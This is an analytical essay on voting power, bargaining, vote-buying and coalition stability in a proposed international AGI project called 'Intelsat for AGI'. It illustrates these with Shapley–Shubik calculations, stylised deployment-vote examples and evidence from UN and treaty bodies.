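In Intelsat for AGI, a major decision needs the US and at least five of the other eight founders, if only founders vote and the two-thirds threshold applies to their votes. Suppose four of the eight agree to always vote the same way. Without them, the US can find at most four partners, one fewer than it needs, so the bloc can veto any major decision.

To calculate the Shapley–Shubik index, we treat the bloc as a single member, which leaves six members who can join a coalition in 720 orders. A decision passes once the US, the bloc and any one of the other four have joined. One of those four is pivotal only if it comes third, after the US and the bloc in either order. This happens in 48 of the 720 orders, so the four together have an index of 1/15, or 0.07. The US and the bloc are interchangeable, so each has half of the rest, which is 7/15, or 0.47.

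Without a bloc, the US had 0.44, the four bloc members together had 0.28, and the four founders outside the bloc also had 0.28. Forming the bloc adds 0.19 to its members' total and 0.02 to the US's, while the four founders outside lose 0.21. At least by this index, a bloc meant to restrain the US would take its added power from the other allies. The US could no longer act against the bloc's wishes, but it would need only one partner besides the bloc and could choose whichever of the four outside founders asked for least.

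The same method shows how the result depends on the size of the bloc.

| Founders in the bloc | Index of each bloc member | Index of each founder outside | Index of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.9% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 44.6% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 5.2% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.7% | 46.7% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 6.3% | – | 50% |

Each bloc member's index is an equal share of the bloc's total. A bloc of four is best for its members, because a fifth member would add little to the total and take a share of it. In a bloc of all eight, each member would have a slightly lower index than it had alone. However, the index measures power as a share of a prize, and eight allies who wanted to prevent a reckless deployment might not care how large their shares were.

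These figures assume that the four always agree. In practice they would need a rule for deciding how to vote, and that rule can matter more than the bloc's size. Suppose all four vote yes if enough of them are in favour, and no otherwise.

| How the bloc decides to vote yes | US | Each bloc member | Each founder outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four always agree | 46.7% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Three of the four must be in favour | 39.0% | 14.4% | 0.8% |
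| All four must be in favour | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% |

If the bloc needs unanimity, any one of its members can prevent a major decision, and each has as much power as the US. However, the project would rarely act. If each of the four members independently favours a change with probability 0.7, the bloc would support 65% of changes under the three-of-four rule and 24% under unanimity.

A bloc can also form around the US. The UK, Australia, Japan and South Korea all signed the San Francisco Declaration. If they always voted with the US, the five would need support from only one of Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands. The US-led bloc would have an index of 80%, and each of the other four would have 5%. Those four could block a decision only if all of them refused. If they formed a bloc, neither bloc could pass a decision without the other, so each would have an index of 50%.

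### Forming a bloc before the negotiation

Forethought proposes that a small group of democracies form a coalition, negotiate a deal with the US, and then, together with the US, invite other countries to join. MacAskill expects forming the coalition first to give the other democracies more bargaining power and make them a stronger check on the US. Starting with a small group should also make agreement faster.

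The timing matters because, after the founding, the US could make ordinary decisions alone, such as changing the 10²⁷ FLOP limit on training runs, and even a united bloc could not stop it. Other founders who wanted a say over that limit would have to get it onto the list of major decisions before they signed. They could also insist on a definition of "two-thirds", which would determine whether each of them had a veto.

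Eight governments negotiating separately might not achieve this. Each could hope that another would risk its goodwill over the voting rules while it pursued something for itself, such as a data centre. A coalition could agree on its demands first and share the blame for making them. Its leverage would depend on whether its members were willing to refuse to join the body.

The coalition's best size may change once the body is founded. Before the founding, all eight governments together could withhold more money, talent and equipment than four could. Afterwards, four of them would each have more power in a bloc of four than in a bloc of eight. The smaller founders might foresee this and ask for a written promise that the eight would keep voting together on major decisions. The promise would be hard to enforce, because the US could offer any member a separate deal.

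Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea all joined the February statement welcoming a panel that the US opposed, which is some sign that such a coalition could form. As a bloc, those five could veto major decisions, and the US would need only their support to pass them. That would leave the UK, Japan and New Zealand with no power, so they would have good reason to ask to join early. But welcoming a panel of experts carried little risk, and confronting the US over who controls AGI would be a much bigger step.

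### How bloc forecasts go wrong

A change of government can move a country into a different bloc within a year, so a forecast based on its past votes can be wrong. The US voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In 2025 the US also warned against "centralized control" over AI. The association links the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

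The more governments a bloc contains, the more likely it is that at least one will leave. If each of four governments has a 5% chance every year of being replaced by one that would leave the bloc, the chance that all four are still in it after three years is 0.95¹², or 54%.

Allies also split when an issue affects the particular interests of some of them. A 2025 text on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems passed by 118 votes to 9. According to the United Nations record, France, Russia and North Korea all voted against it. All three have nuclear weapons, which predicted their votes better than their alliances did.

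Votes on safety might also divide members in an unfamiliar way. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes a September 2026 declaration in which 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for mandatory testing of frontier systems before deployment and raised the idea of an oversight body modelled on the IAEA. The US, China and the UK did not sign. Two months later, the UK and Norway voted against the Russian text, while China voted for it. The declaration is probably a better guide than that vote to how members would vote on testing, though few countries signed it.

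Some recorded votes reflect a government's attitude to the UN more than its view of the subject. In November 2025 a Second Committee text on digital technology passed by 174 votes to 2, with the US and Argentina against, according to a United Nations record. On the day of the Russian text, the US also voted against a resolution on sand and dust storms because it referred to meetings in Tehran. Absences can be even weaker evidence of a government's position. After the vote on digital technology, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia reported that they had meant to vote yes.

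The largest problem is that General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so a government can vote for one to please its partners or its public without changing its policy. The full Assembly is due to vote on the Russian text in December 2026, but even a large shift in that vote would be weak evidence of which governments would accept a binding limit on training runs.

Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of how it will vote than the declarations it signs. The Netherlands did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but it has restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China, even though this reduced sales at its most valuable technology company. On a vote about chip exports, the Netherlands is therefore more likely to side with the US than India, which signed.

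## Working out who gains and how the split of benefits changes the vote

A forecaster can estimate what each member would gain or lose from a decision, even one that no bloc has faced before. Members compare a proposal with what they would have if it failed, so the forecaster measures gains and losses against that default, then counts the votes of the members that would come out ahead. If there are too few, those members may be able to persuade others to switch by offering side payments, which can be money, chips, access to a model or a favour on another issue. The forecaster therefore also needs to know what each member would accept in exchange for its vote.

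### A vote to deploy a model early

Suppose Intelsat for AGI has trained a new model, and the US wants to deploy it before the planned tests are complete. If the vote fails, the model stays unused and nobody gains or loses. Suppose also that early deployment would bring in 100 units of profit, divided among the shareholders in proportion to their equity, and that the risk of an accident would give each founder an expected loss of 3 units, such as a 1% chance of losing 300. All these numbers except the equity shares are invented.

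With 52% of the equity, the US would gain 52 and lose 3, for a net gain of 49. If the other eight founders held equal shares, each would gain 1.875 and lose 3, for a net loss of 1.125. Only the US would then be willing to deploy. Deployment is a major decision, so if only the founders vote and the two-thirds threshold applies to their votes, the US would be five votes short.

The founders would still gain 40 as a group, since they would receive 67 and bear a total risk cost of 27. The US could therefore pay five founders slightly more than 1.125 each, or just over 5.6 in total, and keep about 43.4. The proposal would then pass, and the three unpaid founders would each lose 1.125.

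If two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity, all nine founders must agree. The US would have to pay the other eight at least 9 in total, and probably much more, because each could block the deal alone and hold out for a larger payment. If the nine shared their joint gain of 40 equally, the US would pay out 44.6 and keep 4.4. The definition of "two-thirds" could therefore cost the US about 39 units on this vote.

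Dividing the profits differently could also win the vote. If the founders split their 67 equally, each would receive 7.4, or 4.4 after the risk cost, and all nine would be willing.

| Arrangement | Net gain of the US | Net gain of each other founder | Founders willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits follow equity, no payments | 49 | −1.125 | 1 |
| The US pays five founders the minimum | About 43.4 | About 0 for five, −1.125 for three | 6 |
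| The US pays all eight the minimum | About 40 | About 0 | 9 |
| The founders split their 67 equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9 |

The US would much rather pay five founders than accept an equal split. A smaller change in the shares would also be enough. Each of the eight would break even with 3% of the equity, which would take 24 percentage points in total and leave the US with 43%. With less than half of the equity, the US might no longer be able to make ordinary decisions alone.

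### How far the forecast depends on the risk

The risk cost is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and the forecast is very sensitive to it.

| Risk cost to each founder | Net gain of the US | Net gain of each other founder | Minimum price of five votes | Minimum price of eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | −0.125 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 49 | −1.125 | 5.6 | 9 |
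| 5 | 47 | −3.125 | 15.6 | 25 |
| 8 | 44 | −6.125 | 30.6 | 49 |
| 12 | 40 | −10.125 | 50.6 | 81 |

All nine founders would vote yes without payment if the cost were below 1.875. Above that, the US would have to pay for votes, and it could afford all eight up to a cost of about 7.4 and five up to about 10.2.

At costs between 7.4 and 10.2, the US could buy enough votes to approve a deployment that made the founders worse off as a group. At a cost of 8, it would pay five founders 30.6 and keep 13.4, while the other three would lose 18.4 between them. Requiring all nine to agree would prevent this, because the US would have to compensate everyone. But the same rule could block a deployment that would benefit the group, if some founders demanded too much.

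Governments would probably also disagree about the risk. Suppose the eight founders put it at 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5, which still averages 3. Two would vote yes without compensation, and the US could win the next three votes for a total of 2.4, less than half of what it would pay if all eight agreed about the risk. But if it needed all eight votes, disagreement would raise the minimum price from 9 to 10.25, because the US could not use the gains of the two willing founders to compensate the most worried ones.

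The default, meaning what happens if the proposal fails, matters as much as the risk. Suppose a rival was about to deploy a similar model, and each founder would lose 2 by waiting. Compared with that, each of the eight would gain 0.875 from early deployment, and all would vote yes without payment. A government that wants a proposal to pass therefore has a reason to exaggerate how bad the outcome will be if it fails.

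A member may also sell its vote for less than the harm it would suffer from the proposal. The minimum price of 1.125 applies if each founder expects the proposal to fail without its vote. If the US had already lined up six founders when it needed only five, no single refusal would stop the deployment. Each of the six would bear the same risk however it voted, so even a tiny payment would be better than none. A bloc of four founders could protect its members from this by refusing together.

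### How much a proposer has to share

In the example, the US paid only five founders because paying a sixth would not have changed the result. The political scientist William Riker generalised this idea in 1962. He argued that if the winners divide a fixed prize and everyone knows how the others will vote, they should form the smallest coalition that can win, because any extra member would take a share without adding anything. Uncertainty weakens the prediction, since a sponsor unsure of its partners may buy a few spare votes.

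Riker's principle gives the size of the coalition but not the share each partner must be offered for its vote. David Baron and John Ferejohn published a model of that share in 1989. In their model, one of n members, picked at random, proposes how to divide a prize of 1. If the proposal fails, the members pick a new proposer at random, but a prize received one round later is worth only a fraction δ of its value now.

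Before the next proposer is picked, every member has the same prospects, so each expects 1/n on average. Waiting is therefore worth δ/n, and a member will accept any offer of at least that much. Under simple majority with an odd number of members, the proposer needs (n − 1)/2 partners and keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)

*Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, a set of study notes, works out the limits of this formula. The proposer's share is 1 − δ/3 in a body of three and approaches 1 − δ/2 as the body grows, so it is always at least half.

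With nine members and δ = 0.9, each partner gets 10% of the benefits. Under simple majority, the proposer would give shares to four partners and keep 60%. If six of the nine had to agree, it would give shares to five and keep 50%, and under unanimity it would give shares to all eight and keep 20%. Members outside the coalition would get nothing.

Each of these members has one vote. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) studied a similar model in which members have different numbers of votes. They found that a proposer can usually replace one member with many votes by several with few, so each member's expected share is proportional to its votes. The power indices often give very different results.

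A member that makes every proposal could do better still. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) analyses bargaining over several rounds in which one member always sets the agenda. If a proposal needs q of n votes, and q is less than n, the agenda setter gets its favourite outcome when there are at least n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. If six of nine votes are needed, three rounds are enough. Roughly, the setter can ignore three members' interests in each round, and after three rounds it may have taken something from everyone. The starting default does not protect them, and the outcome may not be the best one for the group.

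People in laboratory experiments share more than these models predict. In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) found that Baron and Ferejohn's model predicted the direction of changes fairly well, and better than a rival theory in which partners divide the prize in proportion to the votes they bring. But proposers got much less than the model predicted, because their partners refused the small shares it predicted they would accept.

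More complicated bargaining seems to narrow the gap further. In the three-player experiment in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), the first proposer's share fell as the number of possible rounds rose from one to two to three. The paper suggests that proposers found it harder to tell which players thought they were weak. A real negotiation among nine governments would be far more complicated than any of these games.

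The 5.6 units that the US pays for five votes in the deployment example are therefore best treated as a minimum. If the five insisted on an equal split within the coalition of six, the US would have to pay them 41.8 units in total, leaving each of the six with a net gain of 7.2. The experiments suggest that the payment would fall between these two amounts.

A deal that everyone would have accepted can also fail because the proposer offers a different one. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), language models represented three constituencies that would receive 41, 42 and 42 points if a vote failed. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first, which controlled the ballot, instead offered a plan worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, which was enough to defeat the plan, so all three constituencies received the fallback points.

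A forecaster who knew only the possible plans would have expected agreement, since at least two of them benefited all three constituencies. If points were transferable, even the plan on the ballot could have passed with a side payment, because the first constituency could have given 10 points to the second and still kept 67. Governments may behave differently from language models, but a forecast for either needs to consider which version of a proposal will reach the vote.

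### When one member has a veto

In the deployment example, the US must belong to every winning coalition, but it can replace any of its partners. In the bargaining model in *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter 1994), members without a veto earn nothing in every equilibrium. They compete to be included until each will accept a deal that gives it only what it would have had anyway.

The result depends on how much members lose by waiting. Nunnari (2021) explains in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* that, in the published version of the model, members without a veto keep something when delay causes large losses, and their share shrinks to zero as those losses disappear. The other founders of Intelsat for AGI might therefore get better terms if the US was in a hurry, for example because a rival was close behind. Winter also studied limiting the power of a veto by setting a deadline for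 the negotiations or adding more members without vetoes.

Nunnari's model covers bodies that meet repeatedly, where each agreement stays in force until a new one passes. Three members divide a fixed sum in every period, and a proposal passes only if the veto player and one other member support it. Suppose the sum is 60 and each member starts with 20. The veto player could propose 30 for itself, 30 for one partner and nothing for the third member. If that passed, the third member would have nothing to lose from a new split. The veto player could then offer it 5, keep 55 and leave the former partner with nothing.

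A far-sighted partner would anticipate this and ask for more in the first round. Nunnari shows that such patience slows the process but does not stop it. There is always an equilibrium in which the veto player ends up with almost everything, whatever the initial split. Limiting how often the veto player can make proposals also slows the process, but the only way to prevent the veto player from increasing its initial share is to bar it from proposing at all.

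The same thing could happen to the equity in Intelsat for AGI. If the US and any five founders could amend the treaty, they could vote to take equity from the other three, and later the US could choose different partners. The founders could prevent this with a clause that forbids reducing a member's share without its consent.

Nunnari tested the model on 96 students at the University of California San Diego, in groups of three with one veto player. Each group divided 60 tokens, worth $2, in every round, starting from a random split. After each round, a die roll determined whether the game continued. The chance of another round was 75% in half of the sessions, to imitate patient committees, and 50% in the other half, to imitate impatient ones.

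| Outcome | Patient committees | Impatient committees |
|---|---|---|
| The veto player gets at least two-thirds | 36% | 43% |
| The veto player and one other share most of the money | 29% | 30% |
| All three get at least a quarter | 23% | 15% |
| Anything else | 11% | 12% |

Once a veto player had at least two-thirds, it kept at least that much from one round to the next 98% of the time in patient committees and 97% of the time in impatient ones. Near-equal splits lasted longer than the theory predicts, surviving to the next round 80% of the time in patient committees and 55% of the time in impatient ones. If those rates stayed constant, such a split would have a 51% chance of lasting three more rounds in a patient committee and a 17% chance in an impatient one.

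The veto players also used the tactic in the example, typically taking tokens from the richer of the other two members and sharing them with the poorer one. In patient committees, their successful proposals gave the partner an average of 9.0 extra tokens and the veto player 7.7. In impatient committees, the partner gained only 5.8 and the veto player 12.8.

Earlier experiments looked at committees that make only one decision. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) found in *Veto power in committees* that groups with a veto player took longer to agree, and that a veto made its holder much stronger when the holder was also the proposer. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one. Sung (2007) describes related experiments in *Essays on veto bargaining games*, where the money to be divided shrank after each failed proposal, by 50% in "urgent" committees and by 5% in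 others. Committees with a veto player again took longer to agree.

Members without vetoes may be able to resist if they can punish one another for accepting a poor deal. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, explain the logic with three people who decide each month which two will share a room. Bella gets 2 from sharing with Ann, 3 from sharing with Carol and 1 from living alone. She currently shares with Ann, so she and Carol would both gain this month if they moved in together. But if Ann and Carol then shared in every later month, Bella would be left with 1. If she gives the future a weight of δ and the present a weight of 1 − δ, she stays with Ann as long as

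3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2

which means δ must be at least 1/2.

Ali and Liu apply the same idea to negotiations with veto players. In a single negotiation, the veto players take the whole surplus. When negotiations are repeated, the members can sustain a more equal split by treating each other according to past behaviour. The eight other founders of Intelsat for AGI could, for instance, agree that any founder that accepted a small share in return for its vote would get nothing from the next deal. This is only one possible pattern of behaviour, and it would work only if all the founders expected it.

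Secret side payments undermine this arrangement because members cannot punish a deal they don't know about. The US could secretly give one founder extra chips, and the other seven would not know whom to exclude. A rule requiring members to disclose payments to one another would therefore help the weaker founders, and the US would have good reason to oppose it.

### Evidence that governments pay for votes

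The best evidence comes from the UN Security Council, whose temporary members serve two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses data from 1946 to 2001 to compare the US aid that developing countries received while on the Council with what they received at other times. A seat raised a country's US aid by 59% on average, or about $16 million a year for a country that received the sample's average of $26 million.

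Aid did not rise in the year before a country's election. It rose in the year of election, stayed high during the term and fell back almost immediately afterwards, although the country's needs presumably remained. This timing does not fit well with two other possible explanations for the extra aid, that the seat drew attention to the country's needs or that the country had become more prominent in general.

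The value of a seat also depended on events no country could have planned for. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. US aid to the Council's temporary members rose by nearly 170% in the third of years with the most mentions, and did not rise in the third with the fewest.

These payments seem surprising given a temporary member's tiny Shapley–Shubik index, and Kuziemko and Werker mention an earlier argument that such members might not be worth bribing. But the index does not measure how much the US wants a particular resolution to pass, or how close it is to having enough votes.

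Kuziemko and Werker analysed who was on the Council but not how members voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, collected 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposals between 1946 and 2015. Temporary members that always voted with the US in a given year received 42% more US aid and 51% more in loans from both the IMF and the World Bank. Those that disagreed even once received no significant increase, although for World Bank loans the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

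The results held when Dreher and colleagues accounted for how closely each country sided with the US in the General Assembly, but this does not rule out every other explanation. A government that was moving closer to the US for its own reasons might have changed its votes and received more aid without trading one for the other.

The US tended to reward friendly governments with its own aid and less friendly ones through the IMF and World Bank, where the American public was less likely to notice. A forecaster who looked only for direct aid would miss the payments made through these institutions. Tanzania, which often voted with the US, saw its US aid rise from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975. Bangladesh moved away from the US in the General Assembly in 1979, and its US aid fell, but it supported US positions on the Council and its IMF loan commitments rose from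 nothing to $85 million that year.

Riker's principle does not fit this evidence well. A resolution needs nine votes, but the US appears to have rewarded members whose votes it didn't need. Dreher and colleagues cite research finding that a unanimous resolution raised American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A large majority can be valuable in itself, so the sponsor of a controversial AI deployment might also pay for more votes than the charter requires.

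Governments can threaten as well as pay. Kuziemko and Werker note that the US cut its aid to Yemen after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq. A threat that works costs the sponsor less than a payment, since the sponsor never has to carry it out. In the deployment example, a credible threat to withhold chips worth more than 1.125 from a founder would win its vote without a payment.

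Members can also bargain by hiding their views. *U.S. Power Politics and the United Nations*, a case study of the Council's votes on the break-up of Yugoslavia, found some signs that the US bought votes with multilateral aid, but no evidence that it did so with its own aid. The study suggests that weaker members obtained payments by keeping their voting intentions unclear. A founder of Intelsat for AGI that thought the risk cost was 1 could claim it was 3 and ask for compensation. Public statements of concern may therefore overstate how many members would vote no.

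Some payments may go to officials rather than governments. In 2010, the *Sunday Times* secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating bribes for their votes at the International Whaling Commission, according to Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010). The reporters posed as agents of a billionaire who wanted votes against whaling, and the film revived old accusations that Japan bought votes in favour of it. Bribing a delegate could cost far less than compensating a whole country, so an estimate of the country's gains and losses would not predict that delegate's vote.

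Money may also influence who gets to vote. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) analysed every election to the Council since 1960 and found that states that gave more aid were more likely to win seats. The paper attributes this partly to their reputation as good international citizens, so a generous donor may have won its seat without bargaining for votes. An AI body with an elected board could show the same pattern.

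### Agreeing on shares before anyone knows the winner

The deployment example assumes that members know what they would receive. Before anyone has built AGI, members do not know which country will build it. This uncertainty can make it easier to agree on how to divide the benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on AI that greatly speeds up research, argues that a country should value a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources more than a 20% chance of having everything.

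The first part of a fortune is usually worth more to its owner than the last. Suppose the value of a share rises with its square root, so that having everything is worth only twice as much as having a quarter. A one-in-five chance of 100% is then worth 0.2 × √100 = 2, the same as a certain 4%, since √4 is also 2. A country with these preferences would therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to the gamble. Most people dislike risk more than this.

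Two rivals can therefore both gain by agreeing on shares in advance, but the gain shrinks as one pulls ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Smallest share the rival would accept | Share left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | Almost 0% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

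In the last row, the leader has already won and has no selfish reason to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about the US and China. They could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty, but once one of them has developed it, that country would have nothing to gain from making such a promise.

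Overconfidence makes a deal harder, though not always impossible. Suppose the US thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and China thinks its own chance is 30%. If neither minded risk, they would demand 90% and 30% of the benefits, which adds up to 120%. With the square-root preferences, they would accept 81% and 9%, which leaves 10% to bargain over. Some leaders might also value being ahead of a rival for its own sake, and they would value the offer of a fifth much less.

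Competition can also reduce the total benefit. If a race would cause accidents or sabotage, a smaller share of a safely developed technology could be worth more than a larger share of what was left after the race. Even a clear leader could then gain from sharing before the race is over.

Forethought proposes fixing the founders' equity before AGI exists, which is the right time for such a bargain, but the agreement would still have to hold once the winner is known. By the time members negotiated the permanent arrangements, the US might already control the most valuable systems, and the other founders would have much less to offer it. Their 15% would be safer if the charter kept the existing shares in place whenever members failed to agree on new ones. Even then, they could lose those shares if the treaty were too easy to amend.

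Side payments have the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the US promised to pay five founders after deploying the model, and they saw only a 50% chance that it would keep its word, each would need a promise of more than 2.25 instead of 1.125, and the promised total would double to about 11.3. The US could avoid this by delivering chips before the vote, but it would then have to trust the founders to vote as agreed.

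## Asking who would stay out or leave

A coalition can win a vote without getting what it voted for, because losing members can leave the body or ignore the decision. A country that expects to lose may never join. The US lost February's vote on the UN's AI panel, but it can ignore the panel's reports. These choices depend on a country's outside option, which is what it would get if it left the body or never joined.

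### Who gains by leaving and who gains by joining

Economists who study environmental treaties use a test from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review the results in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*. Scott Barrett found in 1994 that, without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries would sign. Later work put the maximum at four, however many countries there are, under assumptions that many of these models share.

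Suppose ten countries consider limiting their training runs. A limit takes 5 units of benefit from the country that adopts it and gives each of the ten 2 units in added safety. No country would adopt a limit alone, because it would lose 3. If all ten did, each would gain 20 − 5 = 15. But a country that left while the other nine kept their limits would gain 18, so the full agreement is not internally stable.

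Suppose also that members keep their limits only if the agreement leaves them better off than having no limits. With s members, each gets 2s − 5, so the agreement needs at least three members.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, a third country would join |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | No, a member would leave |
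| 10 | 15 | – | 18 | No, a member would leave |

An agreement of three holds together because it would collapse if anyone left. It produces a total benefit of 45, compared with 150 if all ten took part.

Larger agreements can be stable when countries differ, but Grabisch and colleagues cite a finding that these agreements consist mainly of countries with little to contribute. Similarly, a hundred countries with no frontier developers could sign a treaty limiting training runs. The number of signatories would then be a poor measure of how much the treaty restrained anyone.

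Drafters have at least two ways to keep all ten countries in. A country that leaves saves 5 but loses 2 in safety, so a penalty of more than 3 would make leaving worse than staying. Drafters could instead make all limits lapse unless all ten countries take part. A country that left would then get 0 instead of 18, but this would deter it only if it believed that the other nine would really give up their limits. The WAICO agreement doesn't have this effect, because it enters into force after only three ratifications.

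A forecaster therefore has to judge what the other members would do after a departure. Intelsat for AGI could probably continue much as before if New Zealand left, but if the US left, the other members would lose their largest investor and the host of half the computing power.

### Joining and leaving one at a time

The two-part test identifies stable agreements but doesn't show how countries might reach one. Grabisch and colleagues model countries joining or leaving one at a time, each with a probability proportional to what it would gain. In their example, four countries pollute, and the pollution harms all but one of them.

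Without a cost of leaving, the sequence always ends with an agreement between two of the three countries that pollution harms. The four countries' combined payoff would be 27.8 if all of them cooperated and 25.1 if only the first two did. But the fourth would gain 1.424 by leaving the full agreement, and one of the remaining three would then gain 0.143 by leaving too.

If the penalty for leaving is at least 1.424, in money or reputation, no country leaves the full agreement. However, the countries reach that agreement only if the fourth country starts the process, which happens 19% of the time. The other 81% of the time, they still end up with an agreement between two countries, because the penalty keeps members in without giving outsiders any reason to join.

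A member that leaves WAICO must give notice and still owes any unpaid contributions. These modest requirements might discourage a member from leaving after one lost vote, but they won't persuade a government that doubts the organisation's value to join.

### What Intelsat for AGI offers outsiders

Intelsat for AGI would reward non-members in good standing. To qualify, they would have to give up frontier training and not attack members. Members would receive the same benefits and a few more under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*.

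| Benefit | Member | Non-member in good standing | Country not in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the 10% of equity set aside for countries in good standing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Profit on its own investment | Yes | No | No |
| Paid access to models the project makes available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trade in AI products | Yes | Yes | No |
| A promise not to use AI against its sovereignty | Yes | Yes | No |
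| The right to buy frontier chips | Yes | Not promised | No |
| Votes | Yes | No | No |

Half of the free equity would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If 150 countries were in good standing, a country with 1% of their combined population would receive 0.033% of the profits from the first half and 0.05% from the second. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, that country would receive about $830 million a year without investing anything.

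A country would not lose this money by joining, but it would already have much of what it wanted as an outsider. Suppose good standing, which does not require membership, is worth 6 to a country. Membership adds benefits worth 3, but its money and obligations cost 4. The country would get 5 as a member and 6 as an outsider, so it would stay out. If the project reserved all its benefits for members, the country would get nothing as an outsider and would join.

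Forethought seems to accept this trade-off, describing the benefits as a way to get countries to observe minimal safety standards even if they do not want to join. In the ten-country example, outsiders enjoyed the safety that members provided and did nothing in return. Here, an outsider in good standing would have given up frontier training, which is the main thing the project is meant to get from it. Low membership would therefore be a poor indication that the project had failed.

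The rewards may still be too small to stop a country with a serious AI programme. If its programme were worth 8, it would prefer that to the 6 it would get for good standing. The threat of exclusion from AI trade could change its choice. If the country lost 5 from exclusion, continuing would be worth only 3, and it would comply. But if it made its own chips and had a large home market, it might lose only 1, and it would continue. The threat therefore works best against countries that were unlikely to build frontier AI anyway, and less well against China.

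Exclusion also hurts the members that enforce it. Chip suppliers would lose customers, although Forethought expects a large rise in demand from the project to make up for this. Each supplier might also prefer that the others cut off sales while it kept selling.

The draft treaty classes a country's good standing as a major decision. If major decisions need the US and any five of the other eight founders, any four of those eight could block one. The draft does not specify whether countries start in good standing or have to apply for it. Four founders could protect a trading partner in the first case, or keep a country out of AI trade in the second. The draft is clearer about admission. A country that offers to invest and accepts the rules can join unless a two-thirds vote excludes it. A minority could therefore prevent an applicant's exclusion from Intelsat for AGI, whereas in WAICO a minority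 can keep an applicant out.

Non-members would also have to trust promises from a body in which they had no vote. Buying shares might not help much, because under some readings of the two-thirds rule even China with 23% of the equity would have no power over major decisions, and therefore over its own standing.

The founders also have alternatives to joining. The US would keep only 52% of the profits, so it would make more money alone unless the joint project earned nearly twice as much after costs as a US-only project (1 ÷ 0.52 = 1.92). Forethought therefore relies on other reasons for the US to join, such as foreign talent and secure access to chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project. Forethought thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the US would give up so little control by joining. The other founders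 would join mainly because a US project without them would leave them with little say over AGI and few of its benefits.

### The Seabed Authority without the United States

States set up the International Seabed Authority to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining before such mining became practical. The Authority's rules protect minorities unusually well. Its Council has 36 members, and three of its four chambers have only four members each. Three states in one of those chambers can stop a decision that the other 33 support. Decisions on sharing the proceeds of mining need consensus, so a single objection can block them.

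The United States has nevertheless stayed out. Forethought tentatively suggests that this is because the Authority would not accept weighted voting. The history only partly supports this. When President Reagan rejected the original treaty in 1982, he objected to the lack of American influence over decisions, but also to limits on production and the compulsory transfer of mining technology. A 1994 agreement dealt with most of these objections. It introduced the chambers and guaranteed the US a seat on the Council if it joined. The US signed the agreement, but ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the full Senate has never voted on the agreement.

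Voting rules therefore probably explain part of the US refusal in 1982 but little of its absence since 1994. A minority of senators can block ratification, much as Congress held up the IMF's 2010 reform. The US also has an alternative to joining, which more votes on the Council would not make less attractive. American law lets US companies apply to mine in international waters, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up the permits.

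The case suggests caution about offering a leading AI state extra votes to join. Those votes would do little to persuade a government that expected to do better alone, though they would matter to one that wanted to cooperate but feared being outvoted.

### How long a pause could hold

A country can also stay in an agreement and secretly break its rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this risk for two rivals, such as the US and China, that agree to pause frontier development for 36 months.

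The follower starts six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stopped, the follower would learn less from it as the gap closed, so it would need 12 months to catch up.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore needs less time to catch up with the leader, although neither country's models have improved. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. This catch-up time is also the response window, the time the leader has to discover the programme and restart its own.

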